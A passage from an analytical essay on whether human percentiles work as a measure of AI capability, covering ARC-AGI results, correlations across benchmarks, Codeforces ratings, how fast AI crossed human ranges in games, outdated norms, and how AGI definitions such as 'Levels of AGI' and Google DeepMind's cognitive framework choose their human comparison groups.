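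François Chollet, who devised the test, accepted general settings available to every customer but ruled out software built specifically for the benchmark. He acknowledged that using different settings for different companies makes the comparison less equal, but considered this acceptable if testers report the settings and the cost.

The weakness had nearly disappeared by September. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the new model scored 62.7% when it could keep only the notes it wrote, and 99.9% when OpenAI's software preserved its reasoning. The model needed fewer moves than the median human tester on 96% of the levels. Users who want to know whether a model can solve unfamiliar puzzles should therefore look for results from a set-up like the one they will use.

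### A general factor across models

AI models' scores on different tests are also correlated, which might seem to justify judging a model by a single result. Krakauer collected published scores for 39 models released from 2019 to 2025. Nineteen had results on all five of his main tests, which cover general knowledge, two levels of mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. One factor accounted for 90% of the variation in these models' scores, compared with 40–60% in people.

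If every pair among K tests has the same correlation r, the general factor's share of the variation is

share = (1 + (K − 1) × r) ÷ K

If five tests all correlate with one another at 0.5, their first principal component explains 60% of the variance in scores. Explaining 90% requires a correlation of about 0.88. At that correlation, a model at the 99th percentile of models on one test would be expected to be at about the 98th percentile on another.

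Much of this correlation reflects release dates, because newer models are better at almost everything. Similarly, shoe size and vocabulary would correlate strongly in a school with pupils aged five to fifteen, because both increase with age. When Krakauer removed the average improvement over time, the factor's share fell to 77%. He also cites a 2024 study of 591 models by Ilić and Gignac, in which the share was 66%. The general factor therefore seems to be at least as strong in models of similar age as it is in people.

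The "fall" in Krakauer's title refers to a separate analysis of four tests within shorter periods:

| Period | Number of models | Share of the general factor |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 – February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 – March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April – September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| September 2024 – 2025 | 4 | 64% |

Krakauer suggests that the factor was strongest while every company improved its models mainly by making them larger, and weakened when reasoning models became much better at some tasks than at others. This is plausible, but the samples are too small to show it, as he acknowledges. With four models, the largest factor must account for at least a third of the variation even if the scores are unrelated, and usually accounts for much more. When he instead added the models one by one to a growing group, the largest factor's share stayed above 90%.

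He also found that most pairs of tests correlated negatively once he had removed the general factor, with an average of −0.24, and interpreted this as hidden specialisation. However, the five tests had almost equal weight in the factor, so what remains of each model's scores must add up to about zero, which forces the average correlation to about −0.25. The individual pairs are more informative. Competition mathematics still correlated positively with graduate-level science, and school mathematics with programming.

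Even if models' scores on two tests were perfectly correlated, we could not infer a model's percentile among people on one test from its percentile on the other. On the bar exam, GPT-3.5 scored near the bottom of the human range, while GPT-4 reached the 62nd percentile of first-time candidates. On Codeforces, GPT-4 also did better than GPT-3.5, with a rating of 392 compared with 260, but both ratings were below the 5th percentile. A correlation across models is calculated by comparing each model with the average model on each test, so it doesn't show where that average falls among people.

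A score can look very different when compared with other AI systems than when compared with humans. GPT-5.6's original 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 was a record for AI when OpenAI released the model, but a very poor result by human standards. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* describes the score as "at once so high and so low" for this reason.

Predictions from one model to another can fail as well. Krakauer points out that models are not a random sample from a natural population. Developers design each one to improve on the last, train them on overlapping data and optimise them for well-known tests. The correlation can therefore break down on a new kind of test. In ARC Prize's results, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small both scored 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1, the oldest version of the puzzles, and were about two points apart on ARC-AGI-2. On ARC-AGI-3, Sonnet 5.5 scored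 72.4% and Inkling 2 Small scored 2.6%. Differences in test software may account for some of this gap, but anyone relying on the older tests would have expected almost equal scores.

### People are uneven too

People can easily exaggerate how even human abilities are. Many brilliant mathematicians can't sing in tune, but people don't usually call them jagged. If an average person took ten tests, with a correlation of 0.5 between every pair, their best and worst results would typically be near the 86th and 14th percentiles.

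Claims about what "humans" can do often hide this variation. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026) gives human performance as 100% on every version of the ARC puzzles, but also reports that the average individual scored 60% on ARC-AGI-2, while panels of experts solved every puzzle. A panel needs only one member who can solve each puzzle, so it can score 100% even if every member fails some. A model that scored 84% on ARC-AGI-2 would beat the average person but fall short of the 100% attributed to "humans".

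A more basic objection is that percentiles make the human profile smooth by definition. The median person on each test is at the 50th percentile, so a line through those medians is flat, however different the tests are. If models were the reference population, people would look jagged, because nearly all of them would be at the top for tying a knot and at the bottom for multiplying ten-digit numbers in their heads. "Jagged" therefore describes how a machine's abilities differ from the human pattern, and a machine could have an orderly profile of its own that nobody has recognised yet.

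I think this objection succeeds against treating jaggedness as a defect in the machine.

It is a weaker answer to the practical problem, because users base their expectations on experience with people. A manager who reads that a model is at the 99th percentile will assume it can do what candidates with that score can nearly always do. Some definitions of general AI therefore use a profile of abilities instead of a single level.

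A tester can measure how unreliable a model is on near-identical questions without human norms, by asking each question in twenty different wordings and counting how often the answer changes. People also change their answers when the wording changes, so giving human volunteers the same test would show whether the model is less consistent than they are. But a user deciding whether to trust one answer needs only the model's own error rate across the wordings.

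## Whether percentiles can serve as a unit of capability

A percentile ranks a model against people on one test. Developers and forecasters also want to measure how much models have improved, and for that they need a unit. A good unit, such as the metre, has equal steps, so a gain of ten is the same amount anywhere on the scale. It also stays the same over the years and works for values larger than any seen so far.

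In 1946 the American psychologist S. S. Stevens classified scales by the conclusions they support. Apart from mere labels, he distinguished three types:

| Scale | Conclusions it supports | Example | Changes that lose no information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Which of two cases is greater | Finishing places in a race | Any change that keeps the order |
| Interval | Also which of two differences is greater | Temperature in degrees Celsius | Multiplying by a positive constant and adding another |
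| Ratio | Also how many times greater one case is | Length in metres | Multiplying by a positive constant |

The places in a race are the same whether the winner finishes a second or an hour ahead of the runner-up. The step from 10°C to 20°C equals the step from 20°C to 30°C, but 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C, because zero on the Celsius scale is set at the freezing point of water.

Percentile ranks are a ratio scale for the share of people a test taker outscores, so someone at the 80th percentile outscores twice as many people as someone at the 40th. As a measure of ability, percentile ranks are only ordinal, because the improvement needed to pass another 1% of people depends on how close together those people's scores are.

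### Equal steps on Codeforces

The ratings and percentiles in *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* show how uneven the steps can be. A difference in Elo-type ratings converts directly into odds:

odds that the higher-rated model finishes ahead = 10^(rating difference ÷ 400)

| Improvement | Rating | Percentile | Odds that the newer model finishes ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o to o1-preview | 808 to 1258 (+450) | 11th to 62nd (+51) | 13 to 1 |
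| o1-ioi to o3 | 2214 to 2724 (+510) | 98th to 99.8th (+1.8) | 19 to 1 |

These odds are predictions from the ratings, since OpenAI estimated each rating from the model's results against people.

On a percentile chart 10 centimetres high, the first improvement would appear as a rise of about 5 centimetres and the second as less than 2 millimetres. A reader would conclude that progress had almost stopped by the time of o3, although the second gain in rating was larger. The chart would also exaggerate o1-preview's improvement, because it passed through the middle of the field, where many competitors have similar ratings.

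Quan and colleagues' table of Codeforces users shows that ratings are crowded in the middle. Only five points separate the 73rd percentile (1370) from the 74th (1375). The best user was at 4009, which is 1,852 points above the 99th percentile (2157). The 1st and 99th percentiles are 1,809 points apart, so over half of the range from the 1st percentile to the best user lies within the top 1% of users.

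Converting percentiles into z-scores helps only a little. On a normal curve, the step from the 11th to the 62nd percentile is 1.53 standard deviations, and the step from the 98th to the 99.8th is 0.82. The second step still looks about half as large as the first because Codeforces ratings have a longer upper tail than a normal curve.

Unequal steps also make averages of percentiles unreliable. Suppose one model is at the 95th percentile in two contests, while another is at the 90th in one and the 99th in the other. The first has the higher average percentile, 95 against 94.5. But if we convert the percentiles to ratings using Quan and colleagues' table, the first model averages 1751 and the second 1880.

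Elo-type ratings come closer to an interval scale than percentiles do, because the same difference in rating predicts the same odds of winning anywhere on the scale. They have no natural zero, so a system rated 2000 is not twice as good as one rated 1000. Equal gains in rating also need not be equally useful or equally hard for developers to achieve. A company might find it much harder to gain 500 points near the top than near the bottom, or the reverse.

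### How wide the human range is

Percentiles cover only the range of human ability. If that range is tiny compared with the range of ability among possible minds, a machine could cross it almost at once.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, has long argued that the range of human intelligence is tiny. He places a mouse, a chimpanzee, a "village idiot" and Einstein along a line, with the two people almost touching. The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew a similar picture in *Superintelligence* (2014). They reason that all human brains share nearly the same design, whereas a mouse's brain differs enormously from a chimpanzee's. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) illustrates what this could mean for forecasts. An AI that reached chimpanzee level in 2030 might reach the level of an ordinary person on 1 January 2040 and Einstein's the next day. A percentile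 chart of such an AI would stay near zero for decades and then jump to the top.

The research project AI Impacts tested the idea against history by estimating how long machines took to cross the human range on particular tasks:

| Task | Start and end of the crossing | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner (1957) to above the highest human rating (2006) | 49 |
| Go | Beginner (by 1987) to above the best player (2017) | More than 30 |
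| English draughts | Beginner to above the best player | More than 30 |
| StarCraft, a strategy video game | Beginner to high professional | 21 |
| ImageNet, labelling photographs | Untrained person (2012) to trained person (2015) | 3 |

These figures mostly contradict the idea that AI crosses the human range in a day, but they vary in quality. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (AI Impacts, 2020) takes the start of its chess record from a chart whose sources the researchers could not find. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) bases its early Go levels on informed guesses, because programs seldom entered tournaments. The dates for draughts and StarCraft come from AI Impacts (2020) and *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (AI Impacts, 2020).

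AI's short crossing of human performance on ImageNet covers only part of the human range. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), the untrained baseline was the median accuracy of five people, the researchers and some friends, which was 81%. The trained baseline was the better of two annotators, who was right about 95% of the time. Nobody trains for years to excel at labelling photographs, so the best possible human score is unknown.

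A medical example has the same problem. Johnson, in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy*, studied programs that detect an eye disease from images. She concludes that they took about ten years to go from just below specialist level to slightly above it, though the dates she gives, 1996 and 2016, are twenty years apart. Either way, the programs were already near the top of the human range at the start.

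Chess machines gained about 43 rating points a year from 1957 to 2006. From 2006 to 2020 they gained about 47 a year, rising from 2902 to 3558. The pace hardly changed as they passed the best human player, so that level seems to have had no special importance for their progress.

AI crossed the human range much faster in contest programming than in chess. GPT-4 was below the 5th percentile on Codeforces in March 2023, and in July 2026 an OpenAI system beat every finalist at AtCoder. Crossing times depend on developers' money, computing power and ideas as well as on the width of the human range, so the faster crossing does not show that the range is about fifteen times narrower in programming.

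### Why similar brains can perform so differently

AI Impacts accepts that human brains are very similar but denies that the range of human intelligence must therefore be narrow. In *The range of human intelligence*, it attributes the variation partly to harmful mutations, which arise in every generation. Breaking a random part usually makes a machine worse, but this does not mean that the machine was easy to design or that adding a part would improve it. *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, also by AI Impacts, likewise rejects the argument that AI will cross the human range quickly because human brains are similar.

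According to Slate Star Codex, mutations leave too much unexplained. One alternative it considers is that brains evolved for tasks unlike chess, so most people play it very inefficiently. The blog compares them to a child whose powerful computer runs only the game Minecraft, so the child has to build a calculator out of the game's blocks. Strong players would then be those who can use more of their brain's computing power. But driving uses vision and coordination, which brains did evolve for, and in 2017 self-driving cars also seemed stuck between the worst and best human drivers.

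Another possibility is that machines were never at a human level in any simple sense. A self-driving car with superhuman reflexes and poor judgement on ice may average out somewhere in the human range. This fits the uneven abilities of language models, but Slate Star Codex finds it surprising that the average lands there so often. One of the blog's readers offered a good explanation: people hold contests between humans and machines only where both have a chance, so nobody organises one in compiling spreadsheets.

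Finally, the blog suggests that the range of human intelligence really is immense. Whales vary more in size than all smaller animals do, and humans may likewise vary more in intelligence than all less intelligent animals do.

The width of the human range also depends on the task. AI Impacts reports that the fastest runners are about twice as fast as mediocre ones over 100 metres but four times as fast over a mile. A contributor to *How broad is the human cognitive spectrum* says people seem to differ widely in ability at programming or writing fiction, and much less at tasks that animals share, such as finding a path through a maze. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* questions whether all minds can be ranked on a single scale. If they can't, the human range has a width on each task but no overall width, and Yudkowsky and AI Impacts could each be right about different tasks.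 AI Impacts warns that most of its examples are board games.

### Norms that go out of date

A unit should also stay the same size from year to year, but the size of a percentile can change as the population does. Test publishers therefore renorm their tests every so often by testing a new sample of people and recalculating the percentiles.

Publishers reset the average IQ score to 100 each time they renormed a test, which long hid a large rise in performance. The political scientist James Flynn compared the results of people who had taken both old and new tests. In 1984 he reported that Americans had gained almost 14 IQ points between 1932 and 1978, or about 0.3 points a year. Researchers found similar gains, now known as the Flynn effect, in many other countries, although scores have since fallen in some of them.

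If average IQ scores rise by 0.3 points a year, an average person would score 106 on a test with 20-year-old norms and appear to be at the 66th percentile. A computer program with the same score would fall to the 50th percentile when the publisher renormed the test, even if nobody had changed its code.

Old norms can make almost everyone appear above average. In 1987 John Cannell, a doctor in West Virginia, reported that all 50 states were scoring above the national average on commercial tests for elementary schools. This was possible because the publishers had calculated the average from pupils tested years earlier, and scores had risen since. Cannell also blamed schools for using the same test forms year after year, which let teachers learn the questions.

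Both problems exist in AI testing. Leaderboards still compare the models of 2026 with expert scores on GPQA from 2023, and developers can get to know a public test as well as any teacher. Renorming would solve only the first problem, and it would make progress harder to track, because a model whose percentile stays constant has improved if the population has.

### When the reference population uses AI

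AI can change the scores of the people it is compared with. Suppose a model outscores 900 of the 1,000 people in an online contest. If 100 of those 900 start submitting answers from a stronger model, the first model will outscore only 800 people. It will fall from the 90th percentile to the 80th even though its answers are the same, and honest contestants will fall too.

Codeforces has restricted AI in rated contests since September 2024, when its founder, who posts as MikeMirzayanov, announced the rule. Contestants may still use AI freely for practice. Um_nik, who coordinated one of the site's contests, thinks organisers cannot fully prevent cheating with language models online. Pan, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *FAIR*, explain that organisers of the big on-site contests search contestants at the door and give them computers without internet access, while online contestants work unsupervised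 at home. Pan and colleagues propose checking contestants' online results against their offline ones.

Zheng and colleagues attribute models' falling ratings to organisers choosing problems that were harder for AI. But growing use of AI among contestants would also push a model down the rankings, and the rankings alone can't separate the two causes.

Other organisers have responded differently:

- AtCoder prohibits generative AI in its algorithm contests in principle. AtCoder's *Generative AI Rule Changes for Short AHCs* allows specified code-completion tools in short heuristic contests, where programs are longer.
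- Advent of Code, a yearly series of programming puzzles, dropped its global leaderboard in 2025 and asked people not to use AI, as Cassel (2025), in *2025's 'Advent of Code; Event Chooses Tradition Over AI*, reports. Advent of Code (2026) has no global leaderboard either.
- Some hacking contests allow AI agents. Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* reports that 17 of the top 25 finishers in one 2026 contest used them.

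In the hacking contest, a percentile near the top would compare a model mostly with people who were already using AI models. *The CTF scene is dead* (2026), an essay by a successful hacking competitor, argues that open scoreboards no longer measure human skill cleanly. They may still measure how well people work with AI, which is useful to an employer, but people working with AI are a different reference population from unaided people.

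The evidence from Canada's take-home mathematics contest is weaker than it first appears. The Repêchage gave students who had narrowly missed the national olympiad a week to solve about eight problems. Bradford (2026), in *What Does AI Do for Olympiad Students?*, writes that the cutoff reached a perfect score for the first time and that the organisers ended the contest because of concerns about cheating. The figures from the Canadian Mathematical Society, or CMS, contradict him:

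| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Students who submitted work | 83 | 66 |
| Invited to the olympiad | 21 | 19 |
| Lowest score that earned an invitation | 71% | 81% |
| Median score | 55% | 63% |

The 2026 contest was the last. CMS says it will instead invite more students directly and hold the olympiads earlier, and does not mention AI in its explanation.

The cutoff rose by ten points even though the organisers invited a slightly larger share of entrants, so the increase came from higher scores rather than stricter selection. Students' use of AI could explain the higher scores, but so could easier problems. Bradford, a high-school student in New York, thinks AI has so far hardly affected results in supervised contests.

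The people models are compared with can also change without cheating. Top chess players study with computers, so AI Impacts thinks the human rating record of 2882 is probably higher than it would otherwise have been. Testers could avoid this by fixing the reference population at a date before strong AI existed. They would then have to reuse the questions those people answered, which may be in models' training data.

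### Above the best human

Percentiles can't measure further improvement once a system outscores everyone. A program that beats the best human by one point gets the same rank as one that wins by a huge margin. Researchers have several substitutes, but each lacks something that percentiles provide.

The simplest measure is the margin over the best human. At the 2026 AtCoder algorithm final, the system scored 8,300 points and the best human scored 4,300, which is more informative than a first-place rank. But the margin depends on how the organisers award points and on how one person performed that day. It also has a ceiling. The system solved all five problems, so a much stronger one could have improved the score only by finishing sooner or making fewer mistakes.

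An Elo-type rating against people has no fixed maximum, but it becomes very uncertain when a system always wins. Suppose a model beats a person rated 4009 in all 50 of their contests. A model rated 4800 would have about a 59% chance of doing this, and one rated 5200 about a 95% chance. The perfect record fits both ratings well, although the model rated 5200 would be expected to beat the one rated 4800 ten times as often as it lost.

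Chess programs are rated on games against one another, so their ratings can still distinguish them once they are all better than any human. In 2020, the best program on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list was rated 676 points above the human record. By the Elo formula, that lead gives it odds of about 49 to 1 against the best human, assuming that a rating earned against machines predicts results against people.

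Grace uses similar reasoning for Go. In May 2017 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player. A new version then won 89 of 100 games against the May version, a lead of about 363 rating points. Grace infers that the new version would beat Ke Jie more than half the time if the old one could beat him in more than 11% of games. This is probably right for AlphaGo, but this kind of inference can fail. In 2023 the American amateur Kellin Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against KataGo, a leading Go program, using a weakness that another program had discovered.

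Researchers have also tried measuring tasks by how long people take to complete them. Margondai and colleagues report that the length of tasks AI systems could complete with a 50% success rate doubled about every seven months. Time is a ratio scale because it has a true zero and equal steps. But an eight-hour task is not necessarily twice as difficult as a four-hour one, and researchers can't time people on tasks that no one has completed.

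For language models, the closest counterpart to a chess rating list is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score and has no human reference population. According to Globaia, the index fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Only the differences between scores are meaningful, as on any interval scale. Adding new models and tests can shift earlier scores by a few points, so the index also needs a kind of renorming.

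General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI capabilities to human expertise* adds people to a closely related scale by treating groups of them as if they were models:

| Group | Estimated capability | When AI reached it |
|---|---|---|
| Average human | 0.55 | Late 2022 |
| Skilled generalist | 1.54 | Early 2024 |
| Domain expert | 2.54 | 2025 |
| Top performer | 4.53 | Forecast for October 2027 |

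On this scale, the domain expert is halfway between the average human and the top performer, much as half of the Codeforces range lies within the top 1%. The top level is uncertain, though, because it is based on two scores, one from the best player on a geography test and one from a three-time gold medallist on a set of mathematics problems. In contest programming, AI passed the top human performers more than a year before the forecast date.

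The researchers also left out eight of the 38 tests, mainly common-sense ones that are easy for people but have been hard for AI. With all the tests included, the average human scored above the domain expert. This happened because the scale gives high scores for success on tests that AI does badly on, and ordinary people had mostly taken the common-sense tests, while experts had mostly taken difficult scientific ones.

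A later version, *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), replaces the single score with four. By summer 2026, AI models had passed every human group in scientific knowledge and reasoning and were reaching the level of skilled generalists in agentic work. Experts still led in fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. The order of the human groups was a necessary assumption of the statistical model, so the ranking of experts above average people on its scales is not a finding.

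## Definitions of general AI that use human percentiles

Percentiles can mark a threshold, even though they are a poor unit for measuring progress. Several definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do whatever people can do with their minds, set their threshold by human performance, but the definitions differ on which people to use for the comparison.

*Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) reviews nine earlier definitions of AGI. One defines it as a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. Morris and colleagues, all from Google DeepMind, criticise this definition for leaving open "what tasks?" and "which people?". Shane Legg, a co-author, helped to popularise the definition.

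### Levels of AGI

Morris and colleagues replace the single threshold with levels of performance, which they apply to both narrow and general systems. A narrow system does one clearly defined task or set of tasks, while a general one does a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

| Level | Required performance | Narrow example | General example (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
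| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly | None |
| 4. Exceptional (originally "Virtuoso") | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | AlphaGo | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than all people | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None |

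To qualify for a level, a general system must reach it on most tasks. In 2023, ChatGPT was Competent at short essays and simple programming but not at mathematics or factual accuracy, so it was only an Emerging AGI overall. Morris and colleagues think Level 2, Competent AGI, best matches many older definitions of AGI.

"Levels of AGI" does not say how many tasks count as "most". It predicts that the share will be very high but below 100%, because individual people are also inconsistent but still generally intelligent. It also does not propose a set of tasks, so two testers could apply the framework to the same system and reach different levels.

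### Who counts as a skilled adult

From Level 2 to Level 4, the reference population is adults "who possess the relevant skill". For writing in English, Morris and colleagues would compare a system only with adults who are literate and fluent in the language. This is a low bar for skill, and it is unclear how to set a similar one for other skills. A skilled chess player could be anyone who knows the rules or only someone who plays in tournaments, and a program that beats nearly everyone who knows the rules might lose to most tournament players.

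The framework's examples do not always follow its rule. Morris and colleagues rate the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert because its pictures are better than most people could draw. Most people draw badly, so this does not show that DALL-E 2 was at the 90th percentile of adults who can draw.

Because Levels 1 and 2 use different comparison populations, the gap between them also depends on the task. Hardly anyone reads Sanskrit, so a system that can translate a few simple sentences outperforms almost all adults, but it stays at Level 1 until it matches the median Sanskrit reader. The two levels are much closer together for a skill that most adults have, such as reading a bus timetable.

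A Competent AGI would also be far more versatile than any person. It would have to translate as well as the median translator, do accounts as well as the median accountant and program as well as the median programmer, while few people have even two of these skills.

### Google DeepMind's cognitive framework

In March 2026, another Google DeepMind team, again including Morris and Legg, answered both questions more fully in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026). The paper divides cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or movements), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones.

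Their protocol has three steps:

1. Testers give the system many tasks for each faculty. They keep the tasks private so that no system can train on them, and an independent organisation checks both the tasks and the results.
2. A large sample of people does the same tasks with the same instructions, answer format and tools.
3. For each faculty, the testers calculate the percentage of people whom the system outperforms.

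Burnell and colleagues recommend a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, which in the United States means a high-school diploma. They want the sample to cover a wide range of human ability, but also the knowledge that people usually acquire by adulthood and through schooling. The company's announcement, *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026), mentions a representative sample of adults but no education requirement.

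The education requirement makes little difference in the United States. *Have We Reached AGI?* (2024) quotes census figures that put the share of Americans aged 25 and over without a high-school diploma at 9%. If they all scored below a system at the median of the other 91%, that system would be at about the 55th percentile of all adults. The effect would be much larger in a country where half of all adults left school early.

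Burnell and colleagues describe three hypothetical profiles:

- **Below the median on at least one faculty.** The system has "significant cognitive weaknesses" and will probably struggle with some real-world tasks.
- **Above the median on all ten.** The system will probably do well in many real-world settings.
- **At the 99th percentile on all ten.** The system can match almost anyone in the sample at anything the tests cover. Burnell and colleagues would still want further checks, since no practical sample includes the full range of human ability.

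They considered requiring the system to match the best person in the sample on every faculty, but the uncertainty of a maximum is hard to estimate. A maximum also rises with the size of the sample. The best of 100 randomly chosen people is, on average, at the 99th percentile of the population, while the best of 10,000 is at the 99.99th. Testers who recruited more people would therefore make the standard harder to meet. An estimate of the 99th percentile stays about the same as the sample grows and becomes more precise.

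A single percentile for each faculty can still hide a serious weakness. Memory, for example, includes knowledge of the world and the ability to remember particular events. A chatbot that knows more history than any professor but forgets every conversation could rank above the median for memory if testers averaged its scores for the two.

Google DeepMind does not appear to have published any human baselines since March, or a profile of any real system. It offered $200,000 in prizes for new tests of the five faculties with the largest gaps: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. According to an opinion piece on nocode.tech, *AI Slop Just Won $25,000 from DeepMind*, one of the top prizes went to an entry that critics called "blatant AI slop". Even a good new test would not give percentiles until a suitable sample of people had taken it.

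### The well-educated adult

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) instead defines AGI as a system at least as versatile and proficient in its thinking as "a well-educated adult". Its scoring covers ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by studying how people's scores on many tests correlate. Each ability is worth 10 percentage points, and a total of 100% means AGI.

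| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

The points for each ability are divided among narrower skills. Mathematics is worth ten points, two each for arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability and calculus. GPT-4 earned both points for arithmetic, one each for algebra and probability, and none for geometry or calculus, while GPT-5 earned all ten.

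GPT-5's total of 57% is a sum of points for what the system can do, which makes the score criterion-referenced. It does not mean that GPT-5 outperforms 57% of adults. Anyone can judge by hand whether a system can do the tasks, so the method doesn't require a sample of people.

Hendrycks and colleagues explain that 100% represents someone who has mastered every skill on the list, not someone with a college degree. Their sample questions ask for the molecular geometry of sulfur tetrafluoride and the role of Iran's Guardian Council. Plenty of graduates could answer neither, so many well-educated adults would probably score below 100%. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares definitions of AGI, nevertheless rates their definition highly for specifying its reference class precisely. That rating seems too generous, because a tester recruiting "well-educated adults"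 would not know whom to invite.

The total also depends on the weights. If long-term memory storage counted for 20% and the other weights shrank in proportion, GPT-5 would score 51%. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that other weights would be reasonable and recommend publishing the full profile. They say a system would have a form of "amnesia" if it scored 90% in total but 0% on memory storage.

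In August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and nobody seems to have published a score for a newer model, so the 57% figure is out of date. GPT-5 missed three reasoning points, two of them on induction, which means working out hidden rules. The best models of late 2026 are good at this in the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games. It is harder to guess whether they would earn points for long-term memory.

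### One calculus test and several verdicts

A hypothetical test shows how much a system's percentile depends on the people it is compared with. A system solves eight of 20 calculus problems, and 1,000 American adults take the same test. Based on the census figures, about 910 of them have finished high school and about 370 have at least a bachelor's degree.

Suppose that only 100 of the 1,000 still know any calculus, and that all 100 finished high school. The system outscores 30 of them and the 900 who know none. Of the 70 people who beat it, 65 have a degree.

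| Standard | People compared | Outscored by the system | Percentile | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults with the skill (Morris and colleagues) | 100 | 30 | 30th | Below Competent |
| Adults who finished high school (Burnell and colleagues) | 910 | 840 | 92nd | Well above the median |
| "Well-educated" adults, meaning graduates | 370 | 305 | 82nd | Above the median |
| "Well-educated" adults, meaning mastery (Hendrycks and colleagues) | None | – | None | Fails |

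Burnell and colleagues would combine calculus with many other tasks, so this one result would not decide the verdict on a whole cognitive faculty. The verdicts would also agree much more often on a skill that nearly all adults have, such as understanding a short news article. They differ most on the rare skills that AI companies like to advertise.

### Above the median on all ten faculties

Being above the median on all ten faculties may sound like a description of a fairly ordinary person. Half of all people are above the median on any one faculty, but far fewer are above it on every one. If the faculties were independent, the share would be

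0.5^10 = 1 ÷ 1,024

or about one person in 1,000.

Human abilities are correlated, so the real share must be higher. If scores follow a bell curve and every pair of faculties has a correlation of 0.5, the share is exactly one in 11. One way to produce such scores is to draw 11 independent random numbers from the same bell curve for each person, one for each faculty and one "handicap", and subtract the handicap from each faculty's number. Any two scores then have a correlation of 0.5, because the shared handicap accounts for half of the variation in each. A score is above the median when the faculty's number is larger than the handicap, so all ten scores are above the median only when the handicap is the smallest of the 11 numbers. Each number is equally likely to be the smallest, so this happens for one person in 11.

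A correlation of 0.5 between tests is realistic, because with ten tests it gives a general factor that accounts for 55% of the variation, within the 40–60% that Krakauer reports for people. Even at a correlation of 0.8, fewer than one person in four would score above the median on all ten.

The same reasoning gives the share of people who would meet other standards:

| Standard, with every correlation at 0.5 | Share of people who meet it |
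|---|---|
| Above the median on at least six of ten faculties | 45% |
| Above the median on at least nine of ten | 18% |
| Above the median on all ten | 9% |
| Above the 99th percentile on all ten | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Above the 10th percentile on all ten | About 60% |

A system that scored just above the human median on every faculty would have an ordinary overall score, but it would be unusual in having no weak faculty.

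These figures cast doubt on the claim that a single result below the median shows "significant cognitive weaknesses". By that standard, ten people in 11 have such weaknesses, yet most of them hold jobs and run households without much trouble. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still have to establish how a weakness in one faculty affects real-world performance. If the aim is to find systems that can't do what most people can, a threshold near the 10th percentile would fit better, because most people score above it in every faculty.

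A stricter standard for machines is still defensible, because people can choose work that suits them and ask colleagues for help with the rest, whereas a company may use the same AI system for thousands of different jobs. But a system that meets this standard exceeds "human level", and one that fails it may still be as capable as most individual people.

### Objections to a human standard

In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) argues that "human-level intelligence" has no definite meaning because people differ in education, culture, experience and access to tools, and there is no agreed list of tasks or way of adding up abilities. He also denies that people are general in any formal sense, because they fail at long calculations that are trivial for a computer and much of what they do well depends on the environment they grew up in. He concludes that "human-level" is a sociological comparison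 and cannot serve as a theoretical definition.

A protocol like that of Burnell and colleagues addresses much of the complaint about vagueness, since it would specify the people, tasks and tools. Majumdar argues that claims of AGI are undefined, rather than false, until somebody supplies such details. The result would still hold only for the chosen tasks, and Majumdar proves that a very small change in the mix of tasks can take away a system's AGI status. Any pass mark has this problem to some degree. A system at the 51st percentile for reasoning might drop to the 49th if testers added a few more logic puzzles. Publishing the percentiles with their margins of error would show how small such a change is.

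His point about human generality is a weaker objection to these frameworks, because none of them requires a system to solve every possible problem. An employer or a government usually wants to know whether a machine can do what people do, and a sociological comparison suits that purpose.

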